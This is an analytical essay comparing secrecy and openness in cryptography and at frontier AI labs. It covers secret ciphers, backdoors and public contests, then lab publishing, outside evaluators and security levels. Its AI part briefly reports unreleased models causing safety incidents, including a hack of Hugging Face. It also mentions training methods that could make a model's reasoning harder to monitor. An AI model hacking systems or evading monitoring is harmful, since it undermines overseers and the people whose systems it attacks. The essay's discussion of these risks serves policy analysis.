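| Method now called Diffie–Hellman | Malcolm Williamson, written up August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 |

Ellis got the idea from a wartime Bell Telephone report in which the person receiving a call added noise to the line to hide the caller's speech, then subtracted the noise. Cocks turned Ellis's idea into a workable method in one evening, about six weeks after joining the agency. The recipient multiplies two large primes and gives out the product, and only someone who can recover the primes can read the messages. In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, Cocks says it helped that he hadn't realized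 how many colleagues had already failed. His experience suggests that an organization can get a fresh perspective from new hires as well as from outsiders.

GCHQ told its intelligence allies about the method but did not use it. Cocks thinks the agency was right that the method cost too much at the time. *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption* (Williamson, 1976) estimates that a small computer would take about five minutes to produce 1,600 bits of key. Williamson had also come to doubt the whole theory because he had no proof that the method was secure. He regretted that he lacked the background to understand the relevant published mathematics, and asked colleagues to tell him if they found a flaw.

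Campbell (1999), in *Going to war over prime numbers*, points out that an academic in Williamson's position could have asked the best mathematicians anywhere. Diffie and Hellman had no proof that their methods were secure either, but because they published, many people tried to break the methods and failed, which is the main reason anyone trusts such a method. GCHQ could not get that much testing from a handful of staff.

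Diffie and Hellman also extended the idea by introducing digital signatures, which let anyone check who sent a message, according to the Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. Ellis's history describes GCHQ's work on encryption and key exchange but no signature method. Campbell reports that a leading American designer of systems for verifying arms treaties first heard of signatures from *Scientific American* and started work at once. By 1986 RSA was running in American monitoring equipment around the Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan. The American government had a use for signatures, and its British ally had known the mathematics behind them since 1973, but the designer had to wait until the academics published. Cocks learned from the same magazine that others had rediscovered his method.

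When Diffie met Ellis in 1982, Ellis told him "you did more with it than we did", according to The Irish Times' *Crypto Wars*. GCHQ did not disclose the work until 1997.

Secrecy was probably not the only reason GCHQ seems to have made little use of public-key cryptography. GCHQ wanted to save money on delivering keys, but the method needed special hardware, which wiped out the savings. Academics and companies had other uses in mind, and computers soon became cheaper. GCHQ has released only a few papers, so it may have done more with the idea than the public record suggests. Still, it is hard to find anything Britain gained from its lead of three to six years.

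According to Cocks, one advantage of working in secret at GCHQ is that people share half-finished ideas that an academic would not mention in a seminar, because nobody is competing for credit. He nonetheless decided that the agency could not keep up with outside research by itself. As its chief mathematician, he set up an institute in Bristol where academics spend half their time on GCHQ's problems.

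### What IBM and the NSA knew about DES

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) is the strongest example in favor of the cryptographers who worked in secret. An IBM team designed the cipher around 1974, with advice from the US National Security Agency (NSA), and the government adopted it as a national standard in 1977. The design was public, but the reasons behind it were kept secret. Critics wondered why the key was only 56 bits long and where the cipher's substitution tables had come from. Some suspected that the NSA had planted a weakness. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) came from a staff inquiry into the agency's role.

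The tables turned out to protect against differential cryptanalysis, in which an attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and looks for patterns in how the results differ. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir first published the technique in 1990. Their *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* includes a late note that Don Coppersmith, a member of the IBM team, had just revealed that the team knew of it in 1974. Coppersmith's *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* describes the safeguards, because of which an attacker would need more than 10¹⁵ bytes (about a million gigabytes) of chosen messages.

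The insiders were about 16 years ahead and used their lead to make DES stronger. They kept the technique secret because it worked against many other ciphers, and the NSA did not want to give up its advantage over other countries. Secrecy worked well for an agency that reads foreign messages, because designers elsewhere went on making ciphers that the technique could break. One was FEAL, which the Japanese telephone company NTT published in 1987 and which prompted the first version of Biham and Shamir's attack.

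An attack loses much of its value when it becomes public, because its targets change their ciphers, whereas a sound cipher loses little from publication. If a cipher is unsound, its users need to know. DES benefited from knowledge of a secret attack, but this does not show that it would have benefited from a secret design.

Outsiders also found weaknesses in DES that the insiders had missed or preferred not to discuss. Diffie and Hellman argued in 1977 that a government could afford a machine to try every 56-bit key. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built one for less than $250,000 and found a key in under three days. The NSA can hardly have overlooked the key's length, so that weakness was presumably deliberate. By 1994 Mitsuru Matsui of Mitsubishi had also broken DES with linear cryptanalysis, which needed about a sixteenth as many messages as Biham and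 Shamir's attack. The designers do not seem to have prepared for this technique, and that looks more like an oversight.

### Three secret ciphers that failed

DES at least had a public design. The owners of three other widely used ciphers kept their designs secret, and outsiders reconstructed all three from leaks or from equipment that anyone could buy.

| Cipher | What it protected | In use or standardized from | Serious flaw published | Years |
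|---|---|---|---|---|
| A5/1 | GSM mobile phone calls | 1991 | 2000 | 9 |
| Crypto-1 (MIFARE Classic card) | Transit fares, building doors | 1994 | 2008 | 14 |
| TEA1 (TETRA radio) | Emergency services, infrastructure | 1995 | 2023 | 28 |

A rough description of A5/1 leaked in 1994, and theoretical attacks followed within a few years. By 2000, researchers had shown that an ordinary computer could break the cipher quickly after some preparation. The phone industry had a stronger replacement with a published design by 2002, but many networks still used A5/1 more than a decade later. When other researchers released tools against it in 2009, the industry's trade association called the attack impractical and the research illegal. According to a document leaked by Edward Snowden and reported by *The Washington Post* in 2013, the NSA could process A5/1 calls without the key. Secrecy had delayed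 scrutiny by friendly critics for a few years but had not stopped the NSA from gaining this ability.

Researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands told NXP about the flaw in its MIFARE Classic chip in March 2008 and planned to publish their paper that October. NXP asked a court to forbid publication. The court refused in July, reasoning that any damage came from selling a flawed chip and not from describing the flaw. NXP released a replacement card that used a public cipher, but transit systems had to pay for new cards and sometimes new readers.

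The European standards body ETSI let manufacturers see the TETRA ciphers only if they promised to keep them secret. The Dutch security firm Midnight Blue extracted the ciphers from a radio, warned the owners and waited about a year and a half before going public in July 2023. The firm had found that TEA1 takes an 80-bit key but shrinks it to 32 bits, which leaves an attacker about 280 trillion times fewer keys to try. ETSI rejected the word "backdoor" and said that export controls had determined the cipher's strength. It had already prepared replacement ciphers, also secret, but in November 2023 it agreed to publish both the old and new designs.

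TEA1's designers must have known they were weakening the key, so it is a poor example of an error that insiders missed. Secrecy hid the weakness from customers, some of whom ran power grids and railways and thought they had bought an 80-bit cipher. GSM networks likewise weakened A5/1 deliberately, by fixing ten of the 64 bits in its keys at zero. Outside review matters in such cases because the designer and the user want different things, and even competent internal reviewers work for the designer.

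### The secret designs nobody has examined

These failures do not show that most secret ciphers are bad. Researchers can examine a secret cipher only if it leaks or they obtain a device that contains it, and a broken cipher gets far more publicity than a sound one. Suppose 20 of 100 secret ciphers have serious flaws. Researchers extract ten, choosing ones that already look weak, and break eight. Someone generalizing from these results would conclude that 80% of secret ciphers are seriously flawed, when the true figure is 20%. The public record also lacks most of the ciphers that governments use for their most sensitive messages. It is biased in the other direction too, because an enemy who breaks a secret cipher does not announce it.

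Skipjack is a rare example of a secret cipher that its owner later released. The NSA designed it in the 1980s, kept it classified and declassified it in June 1998. Within a year, Biham, Shamir and Alex Biryukov had an attack that worked on 31 of its 32 rounds (repeated scrambling steps) but not on the full cipher. Either the NSA knew precisely how much strength it needed or it was lucky. Midnight Blue also found no comparable weakness in TEA2, the TETRA cipher reserved for European emergency services.

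The system built around Skipjack proved weaker than the cipher itself. The NSA had put Skipjack in the Clipper chip, which was supposed to let the government decrypt calls with a court's permission. In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T got a device to test and found that users could defeat that feature while still using the encryption. A large agency with excellent cryptographers can apparently design a good cipher without outsiders and still need them to find flaws in the rest of the system.

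### Open contests

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) chose the successor to DES through a public contest that it announced in 1997. It accepted 15 designs the following year, and the competitors tried to break one another's. Deutsche Telekom's entry, Magenta, was broken at the conference where its designers presented it. NIST picked a Belgian design in 2000 and adopted it in 2001 as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). In 2003 the US government, which also had secret ciphers of its own, approved this published design for top secret information.

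AES has withstood attack. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's AI model Claude Mythos Preview sped up the best attack of its type on a weakened, 7-round version by a factor of 200 to 800. The attack still needs an impossible number of messages and does not affect the full 10-round cipher.

The next contest shows how slow public review can be. In 2016 NIST asked for methods that would resist quantum computers, which could break RSA and most other public-key methods in use. One of the 69 designs it accepted for review was SIKE, based on an idea that cryptographers had published in 2011. In July 2022 NIST kept SIKE for a fourth round of study. Within weeks Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven published an attack that broke it completely in about an hour on an ordinary computer. The attack relied on a theorem that Ernst Kani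 had published in 1997.

Eleven years of publication had given SIKE a reputation it didn't deserve, which is a fair point against openness. Most people who read the design did not know the theorem, and the number of readers mattered less than whether any of them knew it. But the designers could not have known in advance whom to ask, which is a reason to publish the design to everyone. If a government had adopted SIKE in secret, its own experts would probably have missed the flaw too, and an enemy who found it would have kept quiet. Instead, SIKE was published, and researchers broke it before it became a standard.

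The contest also took nearly eight years to produce its first standards, in August 2024. A company racing a competitor could seldom wait that long, and in most fields publication would give the competitor the product. A cipher is unusual because its owner loses little when others use it. It also attracts critics who can become famous by breaking it and can usually prove that they have. An ordinary laboratory result would probably attract much less unpaid criticism than AES did.

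AI may make some of that criticism available without publication. HAWK, a signature method, was one of nine candidates that NIST advanced to a third round in May 2026, according to The Hacker News (2026). It had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's AI model Mythos Preview then found a better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. Anthropic told the designers in June and published the attack in July. For a small practice version, the attack cut the work needed to recover a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The full-size versions are still impractical to attack, but their keys would have to double in length to be as strong as the designers intended.

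The person supervising the model was not an expert in HAWK's kind of mathematics. A secretive organization could privately run a similar review on its own designs, so it needs outsiders less than it did in 2022. It would still depend on others publishing their work, since the model began by extensively studying published research. Checking the results can also be slow. Two Anthropic researchers took nearly a month to gain confidence in the AES attack, which the model had found in a week.

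### The cost of not explaining

A design can be public while the reasons for part of it stay secret. In 2006 NIST standardized Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator from the NSA that depended on two fixed constants. In August 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that whoever chose the constants could have kept a secret number that would let them predict the generator's output, and therefore the keys people made with it. Public review had exposed this risk within about a year, but NIST left the standard in place.

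*Failures in NIST's ECC standards* (Bernstein and Lange, 2016) describes September 2013 news reports that the NSA had built a backdoor into the generator as part of a program that cost $250 million a year. NIST withdrew the generator in 2014. The backdoor also endangered Americans. In 2015 the network equipment company Juniper discovered unauthorized code in its products, and researchers found that someone had replaced Juniper's constant with another, apparently to read its customers' traffic.

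People then became suspicious of the agency's other work, including a set of elliptic curves that NIST had published in 2000. A curve of this kind has the form

y² = x³ − 3x + b (mod p)

and nearly any value of b should be safe, as Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, explains. The worry was that the NSA knew of a rare type of weak curve and had picked b to get one. It could not choose b directly, because b came from putting a starting number, or seed, through a function that scrambles it irreversibly. But it could have tried seed after seed until a weak curve turned up. The NSA had supplied the seeds without saying where they came from.

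Jerry Solinas, the NSA mathematician responsible, later recalled that he had made them from a joke, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", but had forgotten the wording. He died in 2023. That October the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda announced a bounty for the phrase, and people searched for it.

Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (October 16, 2026) reported that the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves came from timestamps, not from a phrase. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, reproduced the result with his own program. On several days in 1997 and 1998, Solinas's team started a standard random number generator from the computer's clock and took seeds from its output until one gave a valid curve. About half of the valid seeds never appeared in the standard, and nobody has explained why.

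Valsorda calculates that the NSA would have had barely 30 bits of freedom, or about a billion possible choices, even if it could have picked any second in those two years and any of the first 16 suitable curves that the generator then produced. This rules out the most developed theory of how the NSA might have rigged the curves, which needed 70 bits, or about a trillion times as many choices.

The harm done by the silence is harder to measure. Cook thinks suspicion held back adoption of the curves. Valsorda says speculation harmed public confidence but practitioners had no serious concerns, and the curves became some of the most widely used in the world anyway. The harm to the NSA was clearer in 2018, when the International Organization for Standardization left two of the agency's newer ciphers, Simon and Speck, out of a standard. Several delegations had said they did not trust the agency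 and it had not adequately explained its design choices. The NSA could have explained the curves in 1997 with a sentence about the clock. By the time people asked, Solinas remembered it wrongly, and by his account the colleague who had written the code had forgotten the details too.

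## What secrecy would cost a frontier AI lab

Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, have a strong reason for secrecy because publishing a better way to train models helps their competitors. A cipher's owner, by contrast, loses little when other people use it. The labs especially want to protect algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that materially improve an AI system. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organization RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), cites an estimate that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. That is nearly a threefold gain each year, and a rival that learned the techniques could get much of it without doing the research.

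### What the companies hold back

Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, in 2017. By April 2025, according to the *Financial Times*, Google DeepMind was delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher, quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers now. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, another summary of the same investigation, reports that DeepMind blocked some papers entirely. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, also based on that investigation, reports that DeepMind held back work showing weaknesses in its own models or in OpenAI's.

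Accounts from OpenAI and Anthropic are more mixed. The essay *On closed-door AI safety research* draws on conversations with current and former employees. A former policy researcher at OpenAI said that getting approval to publish had become harder over the years, but Leo Gao, a researcher there, said the company published most of its work on extreme risks. Anthropic researchers said they were largely free to publish safety work, but that teams weighed its usefulness against the effort of writing it up. These are a few people's views, and they concern safety research. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the leading labs had already stopped publishing the advances that make models more capable.

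The companies also keep whole models to themselves. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in November that OpenAI and Anthropic had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people inside both companies were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. That debate is mostly about safety, but the companies also have a commercial motive. Delaney and Acharya (2025) point out in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that a company whose model speeds up research has little reason to sell that help to competitors.

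The companies say much less about which of their own employees can see what. In 2024 Aschenbrenner claimed that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks or compartmentalization. Some access rules have since become stricter. In August 2026 OpenAI began requiring staff to run its Astra model in more secure research environments, after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. But that rule restricts use of a model, which a company can do while still letting its staff share ideas freely with each other.

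### What outside evaluators may publish

A company can let outsiders examine its work without publishing it, but then it has to agree with them on what they may report. METR, an organization that assesses risks from AI systems, used extensive non-public data to study how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because it contained confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose that evidence had been redacted, but readers cannot check much of the reasoning behind those conclusions.

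Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September 2026 that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said something similar days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), citing two people familiar with the discussions, reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over publication. The companies worried that evaluators working inside one company would take its secrets to another. Proposed safeguards included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. That ban would make it harder for evaluators to compare safety practices across companies.

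Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said its established evaluators choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to approve reports by new firms until they know its models better (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). OpenAI denied wanting to sign off on entire reports. It said it normally removes confidential details and lets evaluators disclose any major redactions.

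Even a company that did not want to hide bad news would face some of these disputes, because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For example, a new training method might make a model more capable but also make its reasoning harder to monitor. An evaluator could hardly explain the monitoring problem without describing the method.

Funding further complicates the relationship between a lab and its evaluators. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting company Accenture to place evaluators inside the lab, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better.

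### When computing power is the bottleneck

AI researchers test most ideas by running experiments on expensive computers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes computing power as one of the limits on progress, and says it may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. Security rules that waste staff time therefore slow research less than they otherwise would. Suppose a lab's researchers can prepare 130 experiments a month but its computers can run only 100. If new rules take up a fifth of the researchers' time, they will prepare 104, still enough to keep the computers busy. But the lab can be less selective, because it now has to run nearly every experiment its researchers prepare instead of only the best three-quarters.

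Duplication also does more harm when computing power is scarce. If secrecy leads the lab to spend a tenth of its computing budget repeating experiments that others already know will fail, it has that much less for new ones. Those others may work for a competitor or, under strict compartmentalization, for the same lab.

OpenAI reported that in the week after it restricted access to the Astra model, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on models of that class fell by 59.2%. Researchers moved to other models, whose allocation rose by 17.2%. This increase offset about 85% of the decline, which implies that the total allocation fell by only about 2%.

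This suggests that the rules did not leave computers idle, but it does not show that research output was unaffected, because OpenAI did not report whether the replacement experiments were as useful as the ones they replaced. The rules also covered only one class of models, and researchers would have had fewer alternatives if OpenAI had restricted all its important projects at once.

### Short ideas and shared code

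Many valuable AI insights are easy to explain. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that the central idea of the transformer could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. They see no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect. This makes secrecy more burdensome. A company can keep a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, on a few guarded servers, but to protect an idea it has to restrict what people say, what they leave on their screens and where they travel.

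Aschenbrenner thinks labs can still protect such secrets. An hour of conversation could reportedly give away the whole advantage of some quantitative trading firms, yet these firms keep their secrets. He estimates that only dozens of people at a lab need to know how to implement a given breakthrough. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because trading firms can often use noncompete agreements to keep departing employees from joining rivals, while California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce them.

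Dividing up knowledge inside the company does more harm when teams share code. Many teams contribute to the same model, and a change to the training data may work well by itself but fail when combined with a new design. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that researchers often need broad access to improve the training process and to combine insights from several areas. Code does help security in one way, because a training system with tens of thousands of lines is harder to memorize than the idea behind it.

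### Papers, people and rivals that publish

A lab that stops publishing can still read public papers, so its reliance on them does not by itself make secrecy harmful to its research. Secrecy does more harm if it also excludes the lab from informal exchanges, or if isolation weakens the lab's ability to absorb outside research. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that nearly all frontier progress on algorithms was happening inside companies and that academia had become surprisingly irrelevant. If so, the harm to a lab depends less on its relations with universities and more on whether other companies keep talking to it.

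Much of that talk takes place between friends and former colleagues. One former OpenAI employee said in *On closed-door AI safety research* that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally". Staff who change employers bring ideas with them, so a lab can lose secrets when people leave and gain them when people join. Strict controls would reduce both the losses and the gains.

Secrecy can also drive away staff who can easily change jobs. Delaney and Acharya warn that completely isolated networks, for example, could make it harder to attract people used to Silicon Valley's open culture, and Apple relaxed its ban on publishing AI research after similar complaints. Good researchers also have other reasons to leave. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Google DeepMind was struggling to keep top researchers amid missed deadlines and a staff revolt over defense work. Rules that make the job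 unpleasant are riskier for a lab that is already losing people.

A lab that keeps its research secret loses less by doing so when close rivals publish, because it can use their findings without sharing its own. It also gains less, because rivals may publish the techniques it is hiding. The Chinese company DeepSeek published detailed reports on its V3 and R1 models, which matched leading American models on several tests despite using, by the company's account, about a tenth as much computing power. The reported $5.6 million cost of V3's final training run left out earlier research and experiments, and analysts have put DeepSeek's spending on hardware at well over $500 million. Even so, an American lab that had kept a similar technique secret would have lost its advantage when DeepSeek published.

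### AI agents as researchers

AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, do a growing share of the labs' research. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarizes figures that OpenAI published on November 18, 2026.

| OpenAI's agents | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Completed unaided: tasks that take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
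| Completed unaided: tasks that take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October the agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices. The rise in success may partly reflect better choices about what to delegate. Success also varied widely by task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for running finished models.

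AI agents make secrecy less harmful to a lab in some ways. They do not need to publish to advance their careers, and a competitor cannot hire them away. They can also supply some of the criticism and fresh ideas that a closed lab would otherwise lack. OpenAI's researchers still complained about the agents' judgment, and when asked about particular ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited people. But they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

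Agents make compartmentalization more harmful to productivity, however, because they are most useful when they can see a lot of code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an AI assistant with broad access may reveal one team's secrets to another, so a lab with strict compartments would have to limit what each agent can see. In an OpenAI survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's staff for three months' use of frontier agents, which suggests that such limits could be very unwelcome.

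When research is faster, a delay of the same length also means more missed progress. METR found that on clearly defined tasks, Anthropic's models were improving at about 1.9 times the historical rate, probably mostly because of AI assistance. At that pace, a new employee who waits three months for a background check misses as much progress as used to take nearly six months. Faster research would presumably also help rivals rediscover a secret sooner.

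A closed lab must also check all of its agents' results itself. OpenAI released a large set of AI-generated mathematical results on October 6, then withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. A computer can check many mathematical proofs, but it is harder to tell whether a new training method works or only did well on a few tests.

### RAND's five levels of protection

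In the RAND report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five security levels for algorithmic insights. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it and is meant to stop a more capable adversary. The table lists some of the measures that researchers would notice most.

| Level | Meant to stop | What it asks of researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur hackers | Ordinary precautions, such as strong passwords and a second proof of identity at login |
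| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Security training; secure channels for sensitive work; sharing it only with teams that need it |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Formal compartments, each with its own nondisclosure agreement; no personal devices for research; limits on copying and screenshots; software that watches for unusual behavior |
| 4 | Most operations by leading intelligence agencies | Two people present to open the most sensitive material; remote work only from approved places; reviews of publications and social media; strict rules on foreign travel; reporting of personal relationships |
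| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Government-style clearances; no remote work; nobody in more than one of the top compartments; travel restrictions and possibly living quarters on site |

The first two levels impose little burden, and many companies may already meet them. Level 3 causes noticeable friction, although defense contractors and other security-conscious companies already work under similar rules. Levels 4 and 5 would probably change how the whole organization works. The ban on belonging to two top compartments would be especially hard on AI research, because the same person often has to combine ideas from several areas.

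Level 4 also forbids AI coding assistants that run on someone else's computers. A frontier lab could handle this better than most companies because it can run its own models on site, but it would still have to keep those models within the right compartments.

The experts RAND consulted disagreed sharply about whether security measures that would hurt productivity and collaboration were worthwhile for a particular organization. Those who favored strong security and those who stressed its drawbacks mostly agreed that the threat was real and that the drawbacks would be substantial. The report does not recommend a level of security and leaves that decision to the companies.

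The agreement that costs are high is weak evidence about their size. The report does not measure any loss of productivity, and only one of the 20 participants was an expert in AI research. Most of the others worked in security, so they would know what the rules require but might not know how much a training team loses when it cannot talk to the team that prepares its data. The enormous amount of paperwork that Soviet secrecy rules produced is also a poor guide to the loss, because most of the controls at an AI lab would run automatically.

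### Aschenbrenner's case for strict security

Aschenbrenner accepts that security slows research but argues that the United States should accept the slowdown. He expects advanced AI to be decisive in military competition and thinks China could catch up by stealing what American labs know. A single lab may be unwilling to slow down by 10% while its competitors continue at full speed. But if every American lab did so, the country would still progress at 90% of full speed and keep that progress as an advantage over China, instead of losing it all to theft.

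Better algorithms bring a threefold gain each year, so a lab that secrecy slowed by 10% would still improve by a factor of about 2.7 (3 to the power of 0.9). If the secrets leaked, China would get the full factor of 3 with almost no effort.

Aschenbrenner also expects the government to impose extreme security eventually, and thinks labs would lose less by tightening gradually than by having to do it all at once. The RAND report supports part of this, since it finds that secure buildings, staff vetting and supplier checks can take years to set up. Aschenbrenner also thinks a lead of a year or two would leave time to make advanced AI safe, while a lead of a month or two would not. That benefit depends on the leading lab being willing to use its lead to work on safety.

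The comparison between 90% and nothing is too favorable to secrecy. It assumes that China would get everything without controls and nothing with them, and that it would discover little by itself. Aschenbrenner predicted in June 2024 that China would be stuck without the next breakthroughs, such as new uses of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek published an effective method of that kind in January 2025. Hints from American products may have helped, but the company evidently did a lot of the work itself.

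His argument is also about a country, but the controls apply to a lab. Ideas that pass between two American labs do not reduce the American lead over China and may increase it. A rule against discussing work at parties in San Francisco would stop these exchanges as well as leaks to China. His argument therefore supports measures against foreign spies better than it supports secrecy from everyone.

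### The case for openness in safety research

The case for openness is strongest for research that makes AI safer, because a lab may benefit when its competitors use the results. *On closed-door AI safety research* argues that if labs keep this work private, a competitor may release a model that a known technique would have made safer. Each lab also has to repeat the others' research, and academics have to guess what labs have already tried. Academics may neglect an obvious problem because they assume someone inside a lab is working on it.

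The essay considers several selfish reasons for a lab to withhold safety research, such as wanting to be known as the only safe company or to get ahead of future regulation. It does not show how common these motives are, and says that innocent reasons such as lack of time may explain most unpublished work. But it cites interviews with people at self-driving car companies, who regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage and were reluctant to share crash data.

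There are good reasons to keep some safety research private. A description of how to get around a model's safeguards could help criminals, and some safety methods also make models more capable. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give answers they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the method in 2017 as a way to make AI do what people want, and it later made chatbots commercially successful. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use it to illustrate how much an adversary could have gained from an early leak.

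Labs can share such work without publishing it. In March 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to exchange information about threats and worrying capabilities. As publicly described, the agreement does not appear to commit them to sharing solutions.

### An illustrative calculation

Whether stricter controls help a lab stay ahead depends on how much they slow it down and on how they change the flow of ideas in each direction. Suppose the lab produces 1 unit of new insights a year and its closest rival produces r. A share λ of the lab's output reaches the rival, which would not have found it alone, and a share μ of the rival's output reaches the lab. The lab gains 1 + μr and the rival gains r + λ, so each year the lab's lead grows by:

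1 − λ − r(1 − μ)

Controls cut the lab's output by a fraction c and change the two shares to λ′ and μ′. The lead then grows by:

(1 − c)(1 − λ′) − r(1 − μ′)

Suppose the lab produces 1 unit of research a year and a rival produces 0.8. Before the controls, 40% of the lab's output leaks to the rival and 30% of the rival's output reaches the lab. The lab gains 1.24 units a year and the rival gains 1.20, so the lab's lead grows by 0.04. If the controls reduce both shares to 20% but also cut the lab's own output by 10%, the lab gains 1.06 units a year and the rival gains 0.98. The lab has slowed by about 15% and the rival by about 18%, and the lab's lead grows by 0.08 a year, twice as fast as before.

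Controls help the lab's lead as long as c stays below a break-even value, which comes from setting the two expressions equal:

c = [(λ − λ′) − r(μ − μ′)] / (1 − λ′)

In the example this is 15%. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Break-even loss of output |
|---|---|
| Both shares fall to 20% | 15% |
| The lab still learns 30% of what the rival finds | 25% |
| Leaks fall only to 30% | 3% |
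| The rival becomes secretive too, and the lab learns only 10% | 5% |

The first row fits a lab that learns about its rival through conversations and new hires as well as published papers. The second fits a lab that relies mainly on published papers, which it can keep reading. The third shows that weak controls justify almost no loss of output, which is a serious problem when one person can carry an idea out in their head.

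All of these inputs are invented. A lab could estimate μ by tracing where its last 50 important improvements came from. It could estimate c by introducing controls in some teams before others and comparing how their output changed, although one team's restrictions might also slow the other teams. Leaks are harder to measure, because a lab rarely learns which of its ideas a rival has obtained and cannot know which of them the rival would have found anyway. Nor can the lab determine r from the rival's visible progress alone, because that progress includes whatever the rival learned from the lab.

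### Errors that the calculation leaves out

The calculation assumes that every insight is correct, but some will be wrong. If a lab hides its work, it loses the chance that outsiders might notice the errors, as they did with several secret ciphers. An error in a training method will waste computing power, and the lab may eventually find the cause. That waste could in principle count toward c.

An error in safety research, by contrast, may not slow the lab. If a faulty test led the lab to approve a dangerous model, the lab would move faster, and this would count as a gain under the formula. Keeping the model from the public would not remove the danger. Mills reports that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including the hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't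 make it safe".

Outsiders can find some of these errors in unpublished work. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August 2026 risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. Competitors can also review one another. The Information reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* (September 2026) that the two companies had nearly agreed to do this.

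A lab gives up less of its lead through private review than through publication, but private review reaches far fewer people. The person who could spot a flaw may be someone nobody would think to ask, as with the broken encryption method SIKE. Evaluators also see only what the lab shows them, and when it redacts their evidence, other experts cannot easily check the evaluators' work for mistakes.
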